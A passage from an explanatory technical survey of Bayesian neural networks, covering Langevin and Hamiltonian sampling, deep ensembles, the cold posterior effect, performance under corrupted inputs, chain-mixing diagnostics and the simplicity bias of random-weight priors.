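In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested dropout, ensembles and two other deep-learning methods on three synthetic two-class datasets. All four methods were reasonably well calibrated, but none consistently became less certain on inputs far from the training data, which is one of the main things people want from such methods. Grefsrud and colleagues stress that three small datasets are not enough to establish how the methods behave elsewhere.

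### Walking through the posterior

Sampling methods run Markov chains that, in the long run, visit weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. They don't assume a shape for the posterior. The engineer saves the weights at intervals and averages the saved networks' predictions.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, needs only a small change to ordinary training. With N training examples and a random batch of n, the update is

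wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (εₜ/2) [∇ log p(wₜ) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wₜ)] + √εₜ zₜ

The sum runs over the batch, εₜ is the step size, and zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each direction. Without the last term, this is SGD with weight decay. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the posterior's peak and, at the right strength, spreads them out as the posterior does.

Batches also add noise, which can distort the result. As the step size ε shrinks, the variance of the batch noise falls in proportion to ε², while the variance of the noise the algorithm adds deliberately falls in proportion to ε, so the distortion fades. The standard guarantee requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum. Step sizes proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, meet both conditions. In practice, engineers often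 keep the step size fixed and accept some bias.

The chain explores a single peak quickly but takes much longer to move to another. In the toy example, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, it covers one peak in a few hundred steps. Reaching the other takes about 160,000 steps on average, because the chain has to move against the gradient through a region of very low probability.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists devised in 1987 and Neal later applied to neural networks, makes longer moves. It treats minus the log posterior as the height of a landscape and the weights as the position of a ball. Each move starts by giving the ball a random momentum r. The algorithm then simulates frictionless rolling by repeating three small updates:

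r ← r + (ε/2) ∇ log p(w | D)

w ← w + ε r

r ← r + (ε/2) ∇ log p(w | D)

At the end, the algorithm compares the total energy, −log p(w | D) + |r|²/2, with the energy at the start. If the energy has not risen, it accepts the new position. If the energy has risen by Δ, it accepts the new position with probability e^(−Δ) and otherwise returns to the starting position. Perfect simulation would keep the energy constant, but finite steps introduce errors. The test corrects for these errors, so in the long run the samples follow the posterior exactly.

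The method can still take a very long time to converge. In the toy landscape, the ridge between the valleys is 7.3 units above their floors, and only about one move in 1,500 starts with enough energy to cross it. The method also needs the whole training set for every gradient. A 2021 study applied it to image classifiers, using far more computation than ordinary training.

Using batches of data would reduce the computation, but it makes the accept-or-reject test hard to pass. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024), Paulin, Whalley and colleagues tried a batch version with this test on a simple classifier of clothing images. To reach essentially the same calibration as their Langevin method, it needed steps 100 times smaller. Samplers for large networks therefore usually leave the test out.

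For the toy posterior, the methods return the following, assuming that any method confined to one peak finds the one at 2:

| Method | What it returns | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Both peaks, with their widths | 0 | 4.25 |
| Laplace approximation | One peak, with its width | 2 | 0.25 |
| Variational inference, one Gaussian | One peak, with its width | 2 | 0.25 |
| Dropout at a rate of 10% | One peak, with a spread set by the rate | 2 | 0.44 |
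| Large deep ensemble | Both peaks, without widths | 0 | 4.00 |
| Short Langevin or Hamiltonian chain | One peak, with its width | 2 | 0.25 |
| Very long chain | Both peaks, in proportion | 0 | 4.25 |

Duffield and colleagues simulated a similar posterior in two dimensions and saw the same pattern. They also ran many chains in parallel from different starting points, and the combined samples showed both peaks and their widths. But unless each chain is long enough to cross between peaks, the starting points still determine how many chains end up in each.

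### Whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks, much as a Bayesian forecast does, but the engineer never specifies a prior or computes a posterior. The 2017 paper that introduced the method called it non-Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argued that the method is approximately Bayesian under certain assumptions.

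*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further and argues that the averaging is exactly Bayesian. The proof uses empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior from the data, in this case by maximizing the evidence. The priors with the highest evidence put all their probability on the weight settings with the highest likelihood. If every member of an ensemble has reached that maximum, the ensemble is one of these priors. Its members all give the data the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and averaging the members is exact Bayesian averaging.

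The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than it seems. A prior that puts all its probability on a single best-fitting network satisfies the same theorem, so ordinary training of one network would count as Bayesian too. In the toy example, if the two peaks fit the data equally well, a 50–50 split and a 90–10 split between them both satisfy the theorem. This is the problem described earlier, that choosing a prior after the fact can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian.

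Wild and colleagues place ensembles and Bayesian methods in one family. For a distribution Q over weights, they consider the objective

L(Q) = E_Q[loss(w)] + λ D(Q, P)

where D measures how far Q is from a reference distribution P. If the loss is the total log loss, P is the prior, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ is 1, the only minimiser is the posterior. Dropping the last term gives the objective behind a deep ensemble. Then any mixture of equally good minima is optimal, so the objective doesn't determine the proportions.

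Duffield and colleagues show that adding the right amount of noise to each training run turns an ensemble into a set of Langevin chains. With a lot of data, the required noise is very small, so they regard existing ensembles as already approximating the posterior "in some sense". That is fair for the widths of the peaks, which shrink as data accumulate, but not for how probability is divided between peaks, because weaker noise makes chains cross between them even more rarely.

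Whether ensembles are Bayesian depends on how the word is defined. They average over different explanations of the data, and in the toy example they come closer to the right forecast than the Laplace approximation. But they don't start from a prior fixed in advance or weight solutions by their posterior probability, both of which Bayes' rule requires.

### The 2026 case for sampling

*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling's long-standing reputation for being too slow for real networks is out of date. It recommends training a deep ensemble first and then starting one chain from each trained network, which avoids the slow phase of moving from random weights to a good region. It reports that sampling then takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long.

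The individual studies mostly support this. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, found that sampling took about 10% longer than training for an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, and about 2.6 times as long as training for a small language model. Paulin and colleagues trained their largest network for 30 passes through the data and then sampled for 60. Since sampling is done in addition to training, the total computation was between two and four times that of a single training run.

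The extra time spent sampling can improve predictions more than adding ensemble members. Sommer and Rügamer report that, on a small regression problem about aerofoils, an ordinary ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictions of one sampling chain, and took longer to do so. The networks had only three hidden layers of 16 units each.

For larger models, they collected results from three studies:

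| Study | Network and weights sampled | Task | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommer and colleagues | ResNet-18, 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| | | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sommer and colleagues | Vision Transformer, 22 million | Imagenette | Log loss | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Paulin and colleagues | Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
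| | | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Duffield and colleagues | Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | AUROC | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 |
| | | | Log loss on English | 4.20 | 4.40 |

CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are collections of photographs with ten classes each. Higher values are better for accuracy and AUROC (explained below for the language model), and lower values are better for the other measures.

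The first two rows are the fairest test, because the baseline is a deep ensemble with as many members as there were chains. Sampling clearly improved the probabilities but hardly changed how often the top answer was right. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on five tasks. Depending on the sampler, the average gain over a deep ensemble was about 1% in accuracy or error, and 4 to 10% in measures that score the probabilities.

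The sampler behind those two rows relies on batch noise and adds none of its own. Sommer and colleagues prove that this skews the samples, because batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They correct for it by rescaling each weight according to how much its gradient varies from batch to batch. On a ten-dimensional test problem with a known answer, the correction cut the bias from 0.50 to 0.055. A second safeguard cancels any step that changes the simulated energy by an unusual amount. Without it, the image classifier's accuracy in one run fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

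They also compared methods that start from a single trained network. The Laplace approximation had the highest accuracy, 89.2%, against 88.6% for their own best sampler, but its log loss was worse, at 0.45 against 0.35. A recent variational method had a much worse log loss of 1.62. Sommer and Rügamer's statement that sampling beat both alternatives in this study is true for log loss, but it is true for accuracy only when eight chains are compared with a single Laplace approximation.

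The baseline in the third row is a single network whose weights were averaged over the last part of training, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging many networks' predictions. Paulin and colleagues added a term that pulls the weights back towards the trained solution, so their chain sampled only around one peak rather than the whole posterior.

In Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, Duffield and colleagues sampled only the last attention layer, less than 3% of the parameters, and left the rest fixed. They fine-tuned the model on science textbooks, then had it complete 100 English statements and the same statements in Samoan. They compared uncertainty on the two languages using AUROC, the chance that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty score than a random English one. Using total uncertainty, ten sampled networks reached 0.90, compared with 0.80 for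 the SGD model. Using only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks, which can't be computed from a single network, they reached 0.95. The SGD model was better at predicting the missing English words.

A single long chain did not improve detection of Samoan, apparently because it stayed at one peak. This suggests that the separate starts mattered more than the sampling within each peak. The main comparison did not include an ensemble of ten ordinary fine-tuned networks, which would have shown how much the sampling added.

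### What remains expensive

Sampling around a trained solution takes little compute but does not ensure that the samples cover the posterior. The chains in these studies typically stay near the solutions where they began, so the optimiser determines which peaks they visit and in what proportions. Running more chains finds more peaks, but each chain requires another training run. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee in practice that a chain in a large network has converged. The usual convergence checks help little because two chains can have very different weights that compute the same function.

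Using the samples takes more resources than producing them. The image classifier with 11.2 million weights needs about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Saving 100 settings of the weights from each of eight chains takes 36 gigabytes, and every prediction then requires 800 passes through the network instead of one. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from a single network, even with the work split across ten processors.

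They propose saving most samples to disk and then distilling them into a smaller set that predicts about as well, but they describe this as a research programme, not a finished tool. They argue that a company able to train a model the size of GPT-5 could also afford to store many copies of it. Every query would still need a pass through each copy, however. Sampling only a small part of the model, as in the Llama 3 experiment, reduces the storage and lets the copies share the computation in the fixed layers. It is unclear how much this would help with open-ended text, because many continuations can be reasonable even when no uncertainty about the weights remains.

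## How Bayesian networks perform when the posterior is sampled carefully

An approximate Bayesian network can predict badly because the posterior itself is poor or because the approximation is inaccurate. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these causes by sampling the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation that took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, computed every gradient on the full training set, and kept the accept-or-reject test that samplers for large networks usually omit.

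### The 2021 experiment

They ran the computation on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, which they applied to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A second network classified film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative.

The researchers removed two standard parts of image training because they leave the model without a proper likelihood. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images. They used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images because that number divides evenly among the chips, and they gave the competing methods the same images.

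Each weight in the image classifier had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. On CIFAR-10, each move of the sampler took 70,248 small steps and about an hour. Three chains each provided 240 samples after the first 50 were discarded, giving 720 networks. The run used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with 500 passes for the SGD network.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Same top answer as the sampled posterior | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
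|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On ordinary test images, the sampled posterior beat a single SGD network by six percentage points and an ensemble of 50 networks by one point. It also had the lowest log loss on both image collections and on the film reviews, and it matched or beat the alternatives on most of five small regression problems.

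Its calibration was less remarkable. The single SGD network was badly overconfident, while the other methods were all somewhat underconfident, and the ensemble and the variational network came closest to the right level. Individual posterior samples were often overconfident too. For some test images, one sample gave the true label a probability near 1 and another a probability near 0, and only the average was reasonable.

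The third column compares each method's top answers with those of the sampled posterior. The first row instead compares one chain with the other two. The deep ensemble matched the posterior as often as Langevin dynamics did and more often than variational inference did. None of these three methods, which take less compute than careful sampling, matched it closely, so results from them are weak evidence about the posterior.

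### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported nearly the opposite. They sampled from tempered posteriors of the form

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.01 the formula counts every training example 100 times and, for a Gaussian prior, divides the prior variance by 100. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the highest peaks.

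With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single SGD network. Accuracy and log loss both improved clearly once the temperature fell below 0.1, and even at 0.0001, averaging the samples still predicted better than SGD. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. They noted that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes by mistake, and said they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

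If the prior and likelihood are right, cooling should not help, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one. After one head, for example, the learner with three equally likely coins gives another head a probability of 0.583. A temperature of 0.5 would raise that to 0.643 and increase the expected loss by 0.0075. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on small networks by drawing one from the prior and using it to label synthetic data, and T = 1 was best. So when cooling helps on real data, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

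Wenzel and colleagues thought their sampling was sound. Their method used batches and no accept-or-reject test, but it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic data, and on CIFAR-10 lowering the temperature below T = 1 helped at every batch size from 32 to 256. Their result on film reviews is more doubtful. Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported 81%. They also tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 using their own sampler and a much narrower prior, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss.

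### What causes it

For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation, which the 2020 experiments had used. They tested this by running the 2020 code with and without augmentation. The table gives the results for the network without batch normalisation. The pattern was the same with batch normalisation.

| | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
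| With augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Without augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helps in the first row and hurts in the second. A likely reason is that the sampler uses many versions of each photograph, while the likelihood includes the photograph only once. A flipped copy adds some information, but less than a new photograph would, so the posterior should be narrower than the formula makes it, by an amount nobody knows exactly.

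Augmentation can't be the whole explanation. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues, 2021) found that cooling still helped when augmentation was built into the model in a principled way. Wenzel and colleagues had also tested a network without augmentation or batch normalisation. Its accuracy was 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, with almost identical log loss, and they called the result slightly inconclusive.

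Laurence Aitchison proposed in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) that the labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes. In his model, several people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. Suppose there are two labellers, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. Both labellers say "cat" with probability 0.81 and "dog" with probability 0.01. They disagree with probability 0.18, and the image is then thrown out. The likelihood for an image kept with the label "cat" is therefore the square of the usual likelihood, and with S labellers it is the usual likelihood to the power S. This corresponds to a temperature of about 1/S, applied to the likelihood alone.

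Aitchison's theory also resolves a technical objection from Wenzel and colleagues. They had noted that sharpened class probabilities such as 0.81 and 0.01 don't sum to 1, and that assigning the missing 0.18 to an event that cannot occur would be un-Bayesian. In Aitchison's theory, the 0.18 is the probability that the labellers disagree, which can occur.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. People had curated both datasets, yet without augmentation T = 1 was close to optimal on each. The researchers then simulated curation, using copies of a trained network as the labellers. Cooling brought no benefit when they filtered only the training images, but it helped when they filtered the test images too. Curation can therefore produce the effect, but it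 doesn't seem to be the cause on these datasets.

A more general version of the idea is that Bayesian networks overestimate label noise, regardless of why the labels are clean. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that in regression with a Gaussian process, every temperature gives the exact posterior of some other model. For example, the two-weight model from earlier had a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying both by 0.1. The forecast for the input (1, 0) stays at 0.8, and the part of its variance that comes from the weights falls from 0.6 to 0.06. If the engineer had set both variances ten times too high, cooling to T = 0.1 would correct the error exactly.

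Classification has no such exact equivalence, but engineers can change the likelihood instead. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, showed that augmentation strongly affects how much label noise the model assumes. They also used a likelihood that lets engineers specify the expected noise directly, and the cold posterior effect did not appear, even with augmentation. This is good evidence that augmentation contributes to the effect through the assumed noise.

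The remaining possible cause of the effect is the prior. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard Gaussian prior and found that a typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

Noci and colleagues varied the size of the dataset to isolate the prior's influence. The log-likelihood sums over training examples, while the log-prior is added only once, so a bad prior should do more damage when there are fewer examples. Curation theory, by contrast, predicts the same best temperature at every size. On random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation, the benefit of cooling grew as the number of images fell from 32,768 to 4,096. The same happened with points from two overlapping clusters, where the best boundary is a straight line.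 On this task, the cold posterior also appeared to give simpler boundaries than the ordinary one.

Noci and colleagues also suggest why Grünwald and van Ommen's misspecified regression needed a flatter posterior instead. The regression's prior favoured simple curves, so relying more on the prior helped, whereas the usual prior on network weights may favour functions that are too complicated.

### The state of the question in 2026

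Most researchers in this debate now accept that the cold posterior effect has several causes. Noci and colleagues produced it separately with data augmentation, simulated curation and small datasets. Aitchison had expected more than one cause from the start. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews the explanations and concludes that they all seem to come down to underfitting or overestimating label noise.

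In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate inference methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The results depended heavily on the method and hardly at all on the family of prior. Lowering the temperature markedly improved variational networks with independent Gaussian weights, gave mixed results for the Laplace approximation, and made less difference to ensembles whose members repel one another.

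A possible reason is that independent Gaussians can overstate the variance of predictions, as Odgers and colleagues showed in 2026. In the two-weight model, uncertainty about the weights should contribute a variance of 0.4 for the training input (1, 1). The independent approximation gives 0.67 because it leaves out the tendency of the two weights' errors to cancel. Cooling it to T = 0.6 restores 0.4, but also lowers its estimate for (1, −1), which was already too low.

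None of the seven methods samples the posterior accurately, so these results are weak evidence about the exact posterior. Cheng and colleagues also fixed the scale of each prior and tried only simple families of priors. Earlier experiments by Fortuin and others used a sampler instead of these approximations and found that priors with heavier tails could weaken the effect.

The effect also occurs outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents learned to play simplified Atari games using Bayesian networks that estimate the value of each action, and they scored higher at lower temperatures. Such agents start with very little data, which is when a poor prior should matter most.

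These findings count against the default Bayesian network, but they aren't a reason to reject Bayes' rule, whose guarantee assumes a correct model and exact computation. An engineer who tunes the temperature on held-out data, as Cheng and colleagues advise, may well get better predictions, but in classification the resulting distribution usually isn't the posterior of any model the engineer has written down.

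### Why corrupted images cause trouble

Engineers often recommend Bayesian networks for data that differ from the training set, because averaging over many explanations should make a network cautious. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. The sampled posterior lost its whole advantage, as the last column of the earlier table shows. It did as well as a single SGD network on average and worse on the most heavily corrupted images. Langevin dynamics, a rougher approximation to the same posterior, did best.

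They reproduced the problem with a small network on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. When they added strong noise to the test images, an SGD network still classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single sample from the posterior classified only about 20% correctly. Their first explanation was that each sample fits the training data worse than an SGD solution, and that averaging samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

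*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) traces the problem more specifically to weights attached to inputs that never vary in training. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the output. Every value of such a weight fits the training data equally well, and its posterior is therefore the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks these weights to zero, because only the penalty affects them.

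The difference affects the output only when those pixels change. Suppose 100 of them are always black in training, the prior variance of each weight is 0.2, and the test images contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a network drawn from the posterior, the noise in these pixels adds a random amount to each first-layer unit, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2), or about 4.5, whereas it adds nothing in the network trained with weight decay. Averaging the forecasts would cancel these disturbances in a purely linear model, but not necessarily in a deep network, where they pass through non-linear units.

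A combination of inputs that never changes has the same effect as a single input that never changes, which is why the two-weight model learned nothing about the difference between its weights. Colour photographs have few pixels that never change, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the data probably do little to constrain weights that respond to fine differences between them, and noise creates such differences.

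This account also explains another result on MNIST. Izmailov and colleagues closed the gap with SGD by lowering the temperature to 0.001, but could not close it by changing the scale of the prior at T = 1. A narrower prior shrinks the useful weights along with the useless ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 divides the prior variance by 1,000 but also counts the data 1,000 times, which keeps the useful weights from shrinking.

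So the fault lies in the prior. An independent Gaussian on every weight implies that a corner pixel could matter as much as one in the middle of the digit, and training data in which the corner is always black can't correct that assumption. Good results on corrupted images are therefore poor evidence that a method approximates the posterior well, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest they may even be a sign that it doesn't.

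### Whether the chains sampled the posterior

Lucius Bushnaq, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, doubts that the 2021 experiment sampled the posterior correctly. In his reading, the Bayesian networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. He finds this implausible because he expects the posterior to favour simple functions, which correspond to far more settings of the weights, and expects SGD to generalise no better.

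His premise is wrong for ordinary test data, where the sampled posterior scored 89.6% and SGD scored 83.4%. It is roughly right for corrupted images, but the failure there can be explained without sampling error, because the exact posterior of a weight on a constant input is its prior.

The premise has better support outside the experiment's own comparison. With augmentation, batch normalisation and all 50,000 images, the SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2%. An earlier draft by Izmailov and colleagues gives 90.7% for their three chains together. So the posterior did better in a comparison where SGD was trained without its usual aids. But augmentation adds knowledge, such as that a flipped cat is still a cat, so the higher figure doesn't show that SGD makes better use of the same information.

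Bushnaq's other argument concerns R̂, a standard check on the chains that compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 if the chains sample the same region, and larger if they are stuck in different regions. Izmailov and colleagues computed it for the predicted probabilities on test data, and it was below 1.1 for about 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most individual weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, and Izmailov and colleagues accept that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space. Bushnaq objects that the chains have to mix in weight space because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

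That requirement is too strict for predictions, because two chains exploring equivalent copies of one solution would fail the check on weights but still give identical, correct predictions. Passing the check also wouldn't show that the chains had covered the whole posterior. In the toy posterior with peaks at −2 and 2, two chains that both start on the right would agree with each other but miss half the probability.

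Bushnaq's guess that the chains jumped rapidly between basins (regions of good solutions), and so gave too much weight to small ones, is probably wrong. If a sampler has an accept-or-reject test and moves freely between basins, it spends time in each in proportion to that basin's probability, so frequent jumps would be a good sign. Izmailov and colleagues think their chains were limited because they were "extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes".

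It remains doubtful whether the chains covered the posterior fully. About 9% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 failed the check, and a single chain disagreed with the other two about the top answer for 6% of test images. Pooling the chains raised accuracy by about a percentage point, which suggests that each had missed part of the posterior. In the earlier draft, combining the 720 samples with a deep ensemble raised accuracy again, to 91.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the 9,000 additional images used to train the ensemble.

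Izmailov and colleagues concede that sampling could always miss a region holding most of the posterior. If their chains did miss large basins of simple solutions, the true posterior might predict even better than their samples did, as Bushnaq would expect. Checking this would require an independent estimate of each basin's probability, which R̂ can't provide.

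## Which networks the posterior favours

Bushnaq distrusted the 2021 chains partly because he expected the posterior to favour simple functions. Even without a rule about simplicity, a Gaussian prior on the weights can strongly favour some functions, because far more weight settings compute them than others.

### Random weights and simple functions

A single unit with two inputs is small enough for an exact calculation. Each input is −1 or 1, and the unit answers "yes" if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and "no" otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs and therefore 16 possible functions. If b, w₁ and w₂ come independently from the same Gaussian with mean zero, the functions have these probabilities:

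| What the unit computes | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| A constant answer, or a copy or reversal of one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| One answer for a single pair of inputs, and the other answer for the remaining three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Whether the two inputs match, or whether they differ | 2 | 0 |

For example, the unit always outputs yes when b is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|, and it copies the first input when w₁ is larger than |b| + |w₂|. The last two functions need a hidden layer.

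In larger networks, random weights produce some functions vastly more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible yes-or-no functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r). Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range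 of some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out a function's 128 answers as a string and calculated how far a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, could shorten it. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. They also cite a bound from algorithmic information theory,

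P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. This resembles Solomonoff's prior. The bound does not prove that a network has a bias, only what form the bias will take if there is one, so the case for it rests on the sampling.

A strong prior for the right functions limits test error. Suppose that a learner draws a function at random from the posterior and that the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit all m training examples and 0 for the rest. The evidence P(D) is then the chance that random weights fit the whole training set. With confidence 1 − δ, the learner's average error ε on new cases satisfies

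−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If random weights fit 1,000 two-class examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the test error is at most 7.7% with 95% confidence. If the prior gave every labelling the same probability, the probability of a fit would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 51%, no better than guessing. This bound links the evidence to test error for functions drawn from the exact posterior, a link that MacKay lacked.

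### How much bias is enough

A prior can give each simple function more probability than each complex one and still put most of the total on complex functions, because there are many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 together get about 1,000 times as much probability as those of complexity 50.

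Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias towards simplicity matters by changing its strength. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 tanh units. Larger random weights push a tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small changes in the input can greatly change the output, and the bias weakens. At a weight scale of 1, the total prior probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most of the total probability lay on complex functions.

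They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both versions did badly when it was very complex. Changing the scale of the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, so this comparison alone can't show that the prior caused the difference.

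Mingard and colleagues addressed part of that problem with a second test. They calculated how likely a Bayesian learner is to end up at each level of complexity by multiplying the prior probability of that level by an average likelihood. The likelihood term is (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 of them. The calculation reproduced the main pattern in networks trained with a variant of SGD from 1,000 random starts, at both weight scales and for several targets.

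One referee, in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that the network's good generalisation is puzzling because it can express all 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions and can easily overfit. They added that an infinitely wide network gave very similar posteriors. They also trained larger networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger starting weights were again associated with a prior for more complex functions and with worse generalisation. But nobody could calculate the likelihood term for networks that big, so this evidence is only a correlation.

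The simplicity bias depends on the design of the network. With ReLU units it hardly changes with the scale of the weights, while other units can strengthen or weaken it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists cases in which the bias does harm, such as networks that must represent the sharp edges in an image, or that learn a shortcut instead of the intended pattern. Mingard and colleagues accept that the success of systems like GPT-4 probably depends on further biases that the optimiser introduces. On their account, simplicity explains why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network outperforms another. The volume hypothesis holds that weights that generalise well fill most of the volume that fits the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko regard it as a consequence of the simplicity bias in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

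### The learning coefficient

Counting the weight settings that produce each function works when a function is a list of yes-or-no answers. When a network outputs probabilities, almost any change in the weights changes the function slightly, so it is more useful to measure the volume of weights whose loss is close to the best. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how this volume behaves.

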